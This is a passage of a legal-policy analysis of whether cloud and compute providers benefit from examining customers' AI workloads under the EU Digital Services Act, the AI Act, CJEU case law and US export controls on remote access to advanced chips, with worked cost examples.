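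For a large compute provider, Kuczerawy's concern about over-removal applies better to small customers, who pay little and are easy to replace, than to large ones. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, a 90-day lease of 20,000 chips is worth about $86m. The provider would hesitate to cancel it over a folder of books of doubtful legality, and the customer could afford to sue. With such customers, the greater danger is that the provider does not look, or finds something and takes too long to decide.

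Other scholars thought the debate had focused on the wrong protection. According to Wilman, Joris van Hoboken and colleagues pointed out that the Commission's approach did not protect a host that searched for material but failed to detect and remove it. Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon proposed protecting hosts that decline in good faith to remove material. A provider could then investigate a complaint, reasonably conclude that the customer had done nothing wrong, and remain protected even if a court later disagreed. Her proposal would have addressed the knowledge problem more directly than a clause about eligibility, but lawmakers did not adopt it.

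Buiten (2021), in *The Digital Services Act*, questioned whether the law should require hosts to be passive, given that large platforms moderate extensively as part of their business. She suggested making the liability exemption conditional on a host's compliance with its duties under the DSA, so that remaining passive would not be enough to keep the exemption.

### What Article 7 protects

The Commission included a Good Samaritan clause in its December 2020 proposal for the DSA, six months before the ruling in *YouTube and Cyando*. The final version, Article 7, is narrowly worded. It provides that services "shall not be deemed ineligible" for the exemption "solely because" they carry out voluntary investigations into illegal content "in good faith and in a diligent manner". It also covers other measures to detect and remove such content, and steps that a service takes to comply with the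 law.

The clause "shall not be deemed ineligible" preserves a host's access to the exemption, but the host must still meet the exemption's conditions. Recital 22 confirms that a host can gain actual knowledge through its own investigations, as the Court had held in *L'Oréal*. It also repeats that general awareness of illegal use is not enough.

Read alone, the words "solely because" would let a judge treat a search as one of several signs that a host was active. If a provider had both examined a customer's data and helped to organise it, the examination might lead the judge to find the provider active when the help alone would not. Recital 26 suggests a reading more favourable to providers, under which judges should ignore voluntary searches when deciding whether a service is neutral. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot override an article, so a little uncertainty remains. On either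 reading, a provider that helped to organise the data could still be found active because of that help.

The condition of acting "in good faith and in a diligent manner" appeared only in a recital of the Commission's proposal, and the legislators moved it into the article. Under Recital 26, this means acting objectively, proportionately and without discrimination, with safeguards against removing lawful content. Automated tools must be reliable enough to keep errors as low as possible.

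Suppose a provider's workload classifier, like the one in the earlier example, raises more false alarms than correct ones. It would probably be diligent to ask the flagged customers questions, but not to cut them all off.

In *YouTube and Cyando*, the Court held that using detection tools does not make a platform active, and it did not require platforms to use them diligently. A host that searches carelessly therefore loses the assurance of Article 7 of the DSA but could still rely on that ruling. The DSA became fully applicable only in February 2024, and it remains uncertain how strictly judges will apply Article 7's diligence condition or whether they will let hosts fall back on the older ruling.

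The clause covers investigations aimed at finding "illegal content." A check on whether a customer is training a model does not obviously qualify, since training is lawful, but a provider could argue that the check was the first step in looking for illegal use.

Article 7 is much weaker than Section 230, under which an American service can keep its immunity after learning of illegal material. As Wilman notes, Article 7 is not itself an exemption from liability, so a host that finds illegal material must still act on it to stay protected.

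A provider's position after a diligent search therefore depends on what it finds and what it does next:

| Result of the search | The provider's position |
|---|---|
| It finds nothing illegal | It keeps the exemption |
| It misses something illegal | It keeps the exemption, unless the facts it saw made the illegality apparent |
| It finds something illegal and acts quickly | It keeps the exemption |
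| It finds something illegal and acts slowly | It loses the exemption for that material |
| It wrongly decides that the material is lawful | It can lose the exemption if a diligent operator would have recognised the illegality |
| It wrongly cuts off a lawful customer | The exemption does not help, and the customer may sue for breach of contract |

How quickly a provider must act depends on the case. Wilman writes that "expeditiously" often means within a few days at most. That is usually long enough to decide whether to remove a video, but a compute provider might need weeks to establish where a customer's training data came from. The provider could argue that it had only a suspicion until it finished investigating. It could also suspend the workload in the meantime, but it might then have to compensate an innocent customer.

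The earlier worked example gives a sense of how much Article 7 is worth. There, 2% of workloads each caused $10m of harm, and an examination cost $20,000. Suppose now that examinations miss one harmful workload in ten, and that without Article 7 a provider that looked would count as active and be liable for the ones it missed. The average cost of looking would be:

examination + lost customers + acting too late + missed workloads

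= $20,000 + $9,000 + $18,000 + $20,000 = $67,000

Article 7 removes the last $20,000 of the expected cost of looking, or less if judges would probably not have called the provider active anyway, which seems likely after *YouTube and Cyando*. The provider still pays $47,000 on average if it looks and nothing if it doesn't. For a provider with other reasons to look, the clause lowers the break-even loss per harmful workload from about $4.1m to $2.9m.

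## How the DSA applies to cloud services and AI workloads, and how it may change

The hosting exemption helps a compute provider only if renting out computing power counts as hosting. The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a customer provides, at the customer's request. Recital 29 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lists cloud computing and web hosting as examples, but under the same recital a service's classification depends "solely on its technical functionalities" and needs a case-by-case assessment.

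A cloud storage account clearly qualifies as hosting. A training cluster may also store the customer's data, code and saved copies of the model for weeks, but the customer is mostly paying for computation, which the definition of hosting does not mention. Under Recital 15, a firm that offers some services covered by the DSA and others that are not has to follow the DSA only for the covered ones. A court could therefore treat the storage as hosting and the computation as a service outside the DSA.

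If a compute provider is a host, it is probably not an "online platform", the DSA's term for a host that also spreads its customers' material to the public. Under Recital 13, cloud services are not online platforms when they act as infrastructure for someone else's website or app. This keeps the provider's duties fairly light. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* (2025) describes four tiers of duties, one each for intermediaries in general, hosts, online platforms and very large platforms, and places cloud storage in the host tier.

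### What the exemption covers

The DSA defines illegal content broadly, as any information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. But Article 6 protects a host from liability only for information it stores, and not everything that happens on a rented cluster is storage.

A dataset of unlawful images is the easiest case. The customer uploaded the files, the files themselves are illegal, and the provider is protected from liability until it knows about them. Looking at the files once is often enough to give it that knowledge.

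Model weights are numbers in a file, so they are also information. The customer may never have uploaded them, because the training job created them on the provider's machines. But the job ran the customer's code on the customer's data, so a court would probably treat the weights as the customer's. It is harder to say when weights are illegal.

Whether Article 6 covers a running training job may depend on what the claim is about. If an author sues over copies of a book on the provider's disks, the claim is about stored information and Article 6 applies. The answer is less clear if a fraud victim sues the provider for supplying the computing power that trained the fraudster's model. The provider could argue that Article 6 still applies, because the stored data was illegal in relation to an activity and the article expressly mentions knowledge of "illegal activity". The victim could reply that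 the claim is about the chips, not storage. Either reading seems possible. If the victim is right, national law alone decides the case, and the provider's incentive to look depends on whether that law bases liability on what the provider knew or on what it should have known.

Suppose a customer deploys a chatbot that produces unlawful output, such as a defamatory statement. The provider contributed nothing to the text, and any saved copy is information stored for the customer, so the exemption probably applies to that copy. The exemption fits less well if the machine sends the text out without storing it.

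A firm that runs its own chatbot has a weaker claim to the exemption, because under Recital 18 the exemption does not cover information that comes from the service itself. The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The listing puts ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest duties, but it does not settle whether the exemption covers the answers ChatGPT writes, and it does not classify firms that rent machines to OpenAI as search engines.

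A provider can also lose the exemption because of its relationship with the customer. Article 6 does not apply if the customer acts under the provider's authority or control, which could matter when a cloud company trains models through a subsidiary. Under Recital 20, a provider that deliberately collaborates in illegal activity is not protected. Under the same recital, offering encrypted transmissions does not in itself count as facilitating illegal activity. By analogy, a provider should be able to sell confidential computing without losing the exemption.

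### Why a model is harder to judge than an image

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) studies websites where developers publish AI models for others to download. One of its cases is GPT-4chan, an open language model that Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss researcher, trained further in 2022 on more than 130 million posts from an extremist forum on the website 4chan. He let it post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

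Hugging Face had no policy for such a case. Its chief executive first suggested that the model could stay online with more warnings and without the one-click demonstration. Staff eventually blocked it completely, and one user objected that "a model is a tool". Hugging Face could decide this on ethical grounds, but deciding whether the model was illegal would have been harder.

Gorwa and Veale give two reasons why such decisions are difficult. The first is that a model can contain content. GPT-J, the model Kilcher started from, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. If a simple prompt can recover an unlawful text, they argue, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed file that contains it. A model can also reconstruct things that appear in no single document, such as a biography of a living person assembled from many sources. The second is that people can use the same model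 to research hate speech and to harass others.

A reviewer can recognise many unlawful images on sight, and software can match an image against a list of known ones. But a model's weights file contains only numbers, so a reviewer has to run the model and try prompts to find out what it contains. Even many harmless answers do not prove that the next one will be harmless. Gorwa and Veale point out that a site hosting models may discover a problem only when a model is already widely used. A compute provider has one advantage over such a site, because the training data may be on its own disks. But a private model has no public users to report what it does.

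They wrote that sites hosting models fell into a gap between platform law and AI law. The DSA's duties for hosts took full effect a month after the journal accepted their article, so these sites must now handle notices about models the same way as notices about any other file. The legal status of weights is still disputed. In November 2025, a Munich court held in a case against OpenAI that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights were copies of the lyrics. A week earlier, a London court had held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. Both were first-instance rulings, and the London court was not applying current EU law.

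This uncertainty makes it safer for a provider to examine a model. The provider could seldom tell that the weights were illegal without a detailed legal examination, so looking at them would seldom give it knowledge of illegal content. Opening the training data is legally riskier, but also more likely to reveal something useful.

### What a host must do when it knows or suspects

Four provisions of the DSA can require a host to act, and they have different triggers:

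| Provision | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6 | Knowledge of specific illegal content, or of facts that make it apparent | Remove it or block access quickly, or lose the exemption |
| Article 16 | A notice from any person or organisation | Decide carefully and tell the sender the result |
| Article 17 | The host's own decision to restrict a customer because of its content | Give the customer reasons |
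| Article 18 | Information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety | Promptly inform the authorities |

Under Article 16, a notice should explain why the material is illegal and give its exact electronic location. The article takes account of different kinds of service, so naming the account and folder may be enough for a private cluster.

The provider may then be unable to act against specific items only, as Recital 51 of the DSA calls for. A provider that has handed over a bare machine, or whose customer uses confidential computing, cannot delete one file and may have to choose between switching off the whole cluster and doing nothing. Under Recital 51, a host that cannot remove an item for technical reasons should tell whoever sent the notice. Recital 27 directs complaints to the firm best able to act on the item, which would often be the customer. Neither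 recital clearly excuses the provider under Article 6, because it could still block access to the file by switching off the cluster.

Article 17 of the DSA requires a provider that suspends or terminates a customer because of illegal or prohibited content to explain the facts it relied on. Where relevant, the provider must also disclose that it acted on a voluntary investigation or used automated tools. It therefore cannot open a customer's files, find pirated books and end the lease on a pretext. Customers who value secrecy may hear about the search and switch providers. The duty does not appear to apply if the provider ends a lease because the customer is a barred buyer, since the reason is then the customer's identity rather than its content.

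Article 18 requires a host to promptly report any suspicion of crimes such as terrorism, human trafficking and the sexual abuse of children, but not copyright infringement or ordinary fraud. The report must include all the relevant information the host has. The host does not have to search for such crimes, but Recital 56 confirms that the suspicion can come from its own voluntary measures.

A suspicion is much easier to acquire than knowledge. Suppose a provider examines 1,000 workloads for signs that customers are planning violence or designing weapons. Two of them are. The reviewers flag both, along with 18 innocent customers, such as a vaccine laboratory and a company testing its model's safeguards. Under Article 6, the provider might have to act only on the two clear cases, but it might have to report all 20 under Article 18. If each report costs $25,000 in staff time and legal advice,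 and six innocent customers worth $500,000 each find out and leave, the total cost is:

(20 × $25,000) + (6 × $500,000) = $3.5m, or $3,500 per workload examined

These figures are invented, and $3,500 is small compared with the $20,000 cost of a full examination in the earlier example. But a provider that does not look avoids both costs. The reporting duty makes looking more expensive for the very workloads the public would most want examined. However, a provider that reports a suspicion can leave the investigation to the police, who are better equipped to find out whether it is justified.

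Where Article 18 does not apply, a host has more freedom not to act on its suspicions. *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) describes internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained. Meta's systems detected many of the scam advertisements on its platforms, but the company removed a suspected one only if the systems put the chance of fraud at 95% or higher. An advertisement scored at 80% stayed up, and Meta had a record of its suspicion. A compute provider with a workload classifier would accumulate similar records, which a claimant might use to argue that the illegality was apparent.

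National authorities can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these duties. Recital 41 keeps the duties separate from liability, so a host that handles notices badly can be fined without automatically losing its exemption. Buiten's proposal would have made the exemption depend on compliance with the duties.

### What the ban on general monitoring leaves open

Article 8 rules out a duty to scan every customer's files, but it is less clear whether it rules out a duty to monitor usage metadata, such as power readings. Customers don't store power readings, so the ban on duties to monitor stored information probably doesn't cover them. Article 8 also bans duties to actively look for illegal activity, which might rule out a duty to monitor power readings for that purpose. A law requiring providers to report every training run above a certain size would be more likely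 to comply with Article 8, because large training runs are lawful and the provider would not be looking for illegal activity.

Know-your-customer checks look even less likely to conflict with the DSA's ban on general monitoring. Article 30 already requires online marketplaces to collect traders' names, identity documents and payment details, and to make best efforts to confirm that they are reliable. Marketplaces must suspend traders that fail to correct false information. Article 30 does not apply to compute providers, but it shows that EU lawmakers saw no conflict between checking every business customer's identity and banning general monitoring. The ban is also ordinary legislation, so the EU could create an exception in a later law, subject to the fundamental rights that the CJEU protected in the Netlog case.

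### What the AI Act asks of a compute provider

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes very few obligations on a firm that only supplies computing. It regulates companies that develop AI systems or models, put them on the market or use them, and renting machines to a developer does not count as any of these. For example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but the firm that supplied the computing has no duty to report the training to anyone.

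Article 25 of the AI Act might reach compute providers indirectly. It requires a company that supplies services used in a high-risk AI system to agree in writing to give the system's developer the information and technical access the developer needs to comply with the Act. It is debatable whether rented computing is such a service. Even if it is, the provider would have to give information to its customer, not gather information about it. The AI Act also leaves the DSA's liability rules intact, so a provider that learns something about a customer's model is still judged under Article 6 of the DSA.

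In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act as part of a "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal mainly postponed and eased existing duties. It created no duties for compute providers and did not change the hosting exemption. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) listed the AI part of the package as final by August 2026.

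### Russmedia and the shrinking exemption

The clearest shift from liability based on knowledge towards liability based on care has come from the CJEU, in a case about personal data. An unidentified user of Russmedia's Romanian marketplace posted an advertisement with a woman's photograph and telephone number, falsely presenting her as offering sexual services. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. SCL's *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data in user ads* reports that a Romanian court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court overturned the award because it considered Russmedia merely a host, and the case then went to the CJEU.

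Russmedia had done what the hosting exemption requires, but in December 2025 the CJEU held that this was not enough. Russmedia was a data controller, a party that decides why and how personal data is used, so it had its own duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and could not use the hosting exemption to escape them. *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) explains that the Court held that neither the exemption nor the ban on general monitoring can interfere with the GDPR. Taylor Wessing (2025) concluded that marketplaces in this position must screen advertisements for personal data before publishing them.

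A host breaches such a duty by failing to look, so ignorance does not protect it. WSGR Data Advisor (2025) describes the decision as a departure from long-standing case law. Woods (2025) notes that commentators disagree about how far it extends beyond its facts.

The rule in *Russmedia* probably does not extend to a typical compute provider. Russmedia published the advertisements and used them for its own commercial purposes, whereas a compute provider normally handles personal data only on its customer's instructions, which makes it a "processor" with narrower duties. But if the provider opened the customer's files for its own purposes, it could become a controller for that examination and would need a lawful basis under the GDPR. After *Russmedia*, the hosting exemption would not protect it against a claim that it lacked one. A rule that pushes marketplaces to examine content could therefore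 make compute providers more hesitant to open files. Power readings raise much less difficulty because they seldom reveal anything about an identifiable person.

The CJEU narrowed the exemption twice more in the summer of 2026. In *WebGroup Czech Republic and Coyote System*, it held that a host that uses algorithms to decide what to broadcast can gain control over users' information and so lose the exemption. That holding matters little to compute providers because they do not broadcast anything.

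*AGCOM v Google Ireland*, decided in July, is more relevant. According to Baneke and colleagues, the Court held that Google could not use the exemption for YouTube channels with which it had agreed to share revenue after examining their content. Article 7 of the DSA protects searches for illegal content, whereas Google had examined the channels to choose business partners. A compute provider might do something similar by reviewing a start-up's model before offering it free chip-hours in return for a share of the profits. It could then lose its protection for the material of the customer it knew most about. An ordinary fixed-price lease does not create the same risk.

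All three judgments interpreted the older E-Commerce Directive, but Baneke and colleagues expect them to carry over to the DSA. They also see a tension between requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks on their services and removing their liability exemption if they stop being neutral.

### Proposals before EU lawmakers

The European Commission began collecting evidence for its evaluation of the DSA on December 4, 2026. Its announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, lists the range of services covered and the handling of notices among the topics. Compute providers could use the first topic to ask whether renting out chips is hosting. The announcement does not single out the hosting exemption or the protection for voluntary searches. The Commission aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027, so any amendment that follows is probably years away.

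The proposed law with the most relevant title is the Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission presented it on June 3, 2026, according to *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), a statement from the technology industry group CCIA. It is meant to expand the EU's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign providers, according to *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS). Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) describes a framework with four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy.

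That framework is concerned with whether a customer can trust its provider. That concern can conflict with examining workloads, which is meant to establish whether a provider can trust its customer. If public buyers come to prefer providers that cannot read their data, the law would give providers another reason to sell confidential computing and see less of what their customers run.

Consumer law is moving more quickly towards duties of care. The Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026, with nearly 20 new obligations on matters such as manipulative design, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It relies heavily on the proposed EU KIDS Act, which concerns children's safety online. Such rules require a company to design its service carefully whether or not it knows of a particular harm. But the Digital Fairness Act covers dealings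 between businesses and consumers, so it would not govern a 90-day lease of 20,000 chips to another company.

The EU also has special rules on voluntary detection of child abuse material, but they hardly matter to compute providers. EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, so a 2021 regulation created a temporary exception that let messaging services scan for such material. Lawmakers extended its expiry date from August 2024 to April 3, 2026. A firm that only stores files is not a messaging service, so it never needed the exception to scan them, although it still has to comply with the GDPR.

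A permanent law that the Commission proposed in 2022 would affect hosts more directly. It would require them to assess the risk that people use their services to share child abuse material, and to take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. The Commission also wanted authorities to be able to order scanning, but the member states' governments dropped that power from their negotiating position in November 2025. A duty to assess risk would give a host a reason to learn how customers use its service, even if it knew of no illegal file. A compute provider might begin with customers' identities and the kinds of storage they rent, and might not need to open anyone's training data.

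## US export controls: a knowledge rule that tries to close off ignorance

The customer in the opening example might be acting for a buyer legally barred from using the chips. That possibility falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which restrict exports of American technology with both civilian and military uses. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations. Many of their restrictions apply only if a company has "knowledge" of who will use an item or for what. Copyright's safe harbor also depends on knowledge, but the EAR define the word much more broadly.

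### What counts as knowledge

Under section 772.1 of the EAR, a company knows a fact if it is sure of the fact or aware of "a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer that awareness from the company's conscious disregard of facts it already has or its willful avoidance of facts.

Knowledge under the EAR is easier to prove than willful blindness under *Global-Tech*, which also requires deliberate steps to avoid confirming the fact. Suppose a sales manager thinks a new customer is very probably a front for a company in Shenzhen, and does nothing about it. The manager has knowledge under the EAR, but may not be willfully blind under *Global-Tech* and probably does not yet have actual knowledge.

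The definition still falls short of full constructive knowledge, which would cover everything a careful company would have discovered. It lists "reason to know" as a variant of knowledge, but covers only what the company was aware of or avoided learning. In 2004 BIS proposed a stricter definition, based on what a reasonable person would have concluded was more likely than not. The proposal also included a safe harbor for exporters that investigated warning signs and reported them to BIS. BIS never adopted either part.

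Liability also depends on knowing the facts, not the law. A provider that knows its customer's parent company is in Shenzhen therefore cannot excuse itself by pointing to legal uncertainty, as Vimeo could when its employees recognised a song. Seagate, which makes hard drives, knew it was selling to Huawei but misread the rule, and in 2023 it agreed to pay $300m for making those sales without licences.

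### Red flags and self-blinding

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to the EAR, lists red flags, such as a customer who won't say what a product is for or whose business has no obvious use for it. Under the guidance, a company that notices a red flag should ask about it and then reassess everything it knows. If the concern remains, the company should either drop the transaction or take the matter to BIS and wait.

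In its guidance, BIS also tells companies not to "self-blind". They must not cut off information that reaches them in the normal course of business, for example by telling salespeople to stop customers from discussing the end use. A policy of avoiding bad news does not protect a company, and BIS usually treats it as a reason for a heavier penalty.

BIS has added to its list of red flags over the years. A December 2024 rule on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment added eight, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

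The difference from copyright's safe harbor is greatest in the middle of this table, where a provider is suspicious but not sure:

| Situation | Copyright safe harbor | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| No warning signs | No need to search | No general duty to check what the customer says |
| A warning sign, and the provider does not ask | Protection continues | BIS may infer knowledge |
| Managers tell staff not to ask | Protection continues unless this amounts to willful blindness | BIS may infer knowledge and increase the penalty |
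| The provider asks and gets a convincing answer | Protection continues | The transaction can go ahead |
| The provider confirms the problem | Remove the material quickly | Get a licence or refuse the business |

The engineer who noticed an unexplained training run has found something close to a red flag, because the customer had described a different use. A copyright lawyer could advise the provider not to investigate, whereas an export lawyer would advise it to call the customer.

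The first row, however, leaves room for a provider to stay ignorant by never collecting information. The warning against self-blinding covers information that would normally reach the company, and does not clearly require it to collect more. A provider that deletes its power logs after a tip goes against the warning, but one that has never logged power by customer, because it only needed a total for the electricity bill, has not cut off any information.

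### Rented computing before November 2026

For years these definitions hardly mattered to compute providers, because BIS did not regard renting out a computer as exporting it. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the agency concluded in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computational capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in another country, and the data centre needed no licence to serve it.

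In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a different approach, based on emergency powers against cyberattacks. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its ultimate owners, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models capable of assisting cyberattacks.

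The proposal would have required providers to check a customer's identity whether or not they suspected anything. Skipping the check would itself have been a violation, so a provider could not have gained anything by not knowing who its customer was. But Commerce had not finalised the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI reporting duty. The identity checks rested on an order from Trump's first term, which remained in force. No final rule appears to have been issued.

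In January 2025, the Biden administration had tried another approach with BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. If an American provider trained such a model for a foreign customer and the weights then went abroad, that transfer was an export. BIS added a red flag to warn providers that help train advanced models about this risk. To respond, a provider would have needed to know where the customer was based and roughly how large the training run was, which billing data can indicate.

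BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it removed most of the rule, including the classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even if part of the red flag remains, the export it warned about no longer needs a licence under that classification.

When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance on older powers that covered some rented computing. A company might need a licence if it knew that chips, or its own services, would help train a model for a party headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Separate guidance listed warning signs of diversion, such as a data centre operator that could not confirm it had the power and cooling to run the chips it was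 buying.

The first document set a test that was hard for a compute provider to apply. A provider cannot tell from power readings or invoices whether a model will serve an intelligence agency, and may not be able to tell from the customer's code either, because the answer depends on the model's purpose. A provider that examined nothing faced little legal risk under the document.

### The November 2026 rule

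BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency collects comments. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips with knowledge that they will be used in a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or "Country Group D:5". According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, that group contains more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea. The location of the data centre doesn't matter, so the rule can apply to one in Norway.

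**The threshold.** A large amount means more than 12,000,000 of "aggregate TPP", or total processing performance, a measure that BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) brought into the chip controls. For a single chip,

TPP = peak speed, in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or, by the same calculation, about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. If the 20,000 chips in the opening example were H100s, they would total about 26 times the threshold.

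TPP measures speed, so the length of the lease does not affect it. Under Heim and colleagues' assumptions for a 10^26-operation run, 760 H100s working for a year would not reach 10^25 operations, the level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. BIS has thus set the threshold well below a frontier training cluster, but a company willing to take longer could do useful work just under it.

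Spreading a customer's workloads across several sites may not keep a provider under the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts sites together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese customer rents 500 H100s in Johor and 500 in Jakarta, each site supplies 7.9 million TPP. If the sites count as linked, the total is 15.8 million and the provider needs a licence.

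It is less clear whether BIS would also add up different customers. The preamble refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as covering access by companies, in the plural. The difference matters for a data centre that rents 500 chips to each of two unrelated Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster advises industry to comment on the threshold and the method of aggregation, and operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve such customers from the rest.

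Licence requirements under the EAR can still apply after chips are sold to an innocent data centre, because a transfer within a foreign country includes a change in who uses an item or for what. If a data centre in Norway buys chips for European customers and later leases 1,000 of them to a company from Shenzhen, the owner or operator must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. The same presumably applies if a Chinese group buys an existing customer halfway through its lease. A single check at sign-up is therefore not enough, and a provider has a reason to keep checking who owns its customers.

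A data centre that was already supplying more than the threshold to such companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions", which could be worse than a fine for a business that must keep buying American chips to stay competitive. A provider that has never asked who owns its customers therefore has to find out before the same deadline.

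BIS states in the rule's summary that data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. Under the older guidance, a company with no red flags could generally take the customer's word. But BIS describes the checks as "part of complying" with the licence requirement, which depends on knowledge. A provider that skipped the checks would be hard to punish if it had no Chinese customers. If it did have Chinese customers, the skipped checks would be good evidence of willful avoidance.

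BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.24 case by case, so discovering a Chinese parent does not automatically mean losing the customer. A compute provider therefore has less to lose from discovery than a host under a safe harbor, which has to remove what it finds. In January 2026, BIS also moved sales of chips such as the Nvidia H200 to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions, but the version in the Federal Register (2026) kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies' sites in other countries. A Chinese company that wants to use H200s in Norway may therefore have a better chance of approval if it rents them than if it buys them.

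A second part of the November rule applies regardless of what the exporter knows about the end use or the customer. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted. The seller always knows which country it is shipping to, so it gains nothing from ignorance. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), but the exemption does not excuse an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia from section 744.24.

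### Who the customer is, and what the workload does

A provider can comply with nearly all of section 744.24 without learning anything about a workload. It has to know where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, how many chips the customer can use, and which of its own sites are linked. It can find the headquarters through company registers and identity checks, and it already has the other information. Confidential computing does not prevent any of this, because it hides the customer's data but not the customer's name or bill.

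This is a large change from the May 2025 guidance. BIS moved the legal question from what a model was for, which a provider could hardly discover, to who was renting the machines, which it usually can. This made knowledge easier to acquire and harder to deny, but the purpose of the workload mostly stopped mattering. A provider needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese hospital group training a model that reads X-rays, but not to rent 10,000 to a criminal gang in an unlisted country training a model for fraud. The rule also gives the provider no reason to look for pirated books.

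The exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show their users. BIS exempts these because it thinks they do not pose the same threat. A provider serving a Chinese retailer benefits from knowing what the workload is, because a recommender needs no licence and a language model does.

It is uncertain how closely the provider would have to look. It might simply ask for a signed statement. Usage metadata would help only a little in verifying the statement, because a classifier that detects training would flag both a customer honestly training a recommender system and one secretly training a chatbot. A better check would compare the model's design with known patterns or inspect the code. If the provider saw signs that the statement was false and carried on, the ordinary rule on red flags would apply. This small part of the regulation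 is a rare example of a law that rewards a compute provider for understanding what its customer runs.

### Whether ignorance still pays

Some invented figures show how the incentive has changed. Take the 90-day lease worth $86m, and suppose that one customer in 100 at this scale secretly has a Chinese parent. A thorough ownership check costs $20,000. If the check finds a Chinese parent and BIS refuses a licence, the provider loses $20m in profit. The average cost of looking is:

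$20,000 + (1% × $20m) = $220,000

The law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction. If the transaction is the lease, the maximum is $172m, or $1.72m when averaged over all customers. Looking is cheaper if the chance that BIS discovers the violation, proves knowledge and imposes the full penalty is above about 13%. If the provider loses only $5m, because chips are scarce and it can rent them to somebody else within weeks, the threshold falls to about 4%. The threat to cut off future chips would lower it further.

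Whether a provider is better off not looking under the export control rule depends on how well BIS enforces it. A provider that expected BIS never to find the customer would still be better off not looking. For contributory copyright infringement, the chance that the customer is found hardly matters after *Cox*.

Export controls also give providers quite a strong reason not to look in one situation. Under General Prohibition Ten of the EAR, nobody may sell, use, store or service an item while knowing that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it. Suppose a provider reviews its purchase records and discovers that a dealer shipped its 20,000 chips without a necessary licence. Before the review, it could use the chips, which are worth $600m at $30,000 each. Now it may not switch them on without permission from BIS.

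Morrison Foerster reports that in the November rule BIS included "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. If BIS is right that some of these were unlawful, a provider that reviews its past deployments carefully might learn something that stops its business. But a provider that deliberately avoids the review risks an inference that it knew, and BIS gives credit to companies that report their own violations. Still, a lawyer might well advise checking new customers thoroughly and approaching old transactions with great care.

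### Enforcement that turned on knowledge

The published cases mostly concern goods and software, not rented computing. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140m over sales to a Chinese military university. The university had been on a US restricted list since 2015, and Cadence sold to it under a different customer name. Employees in China knew who the real customer was, and one told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive.

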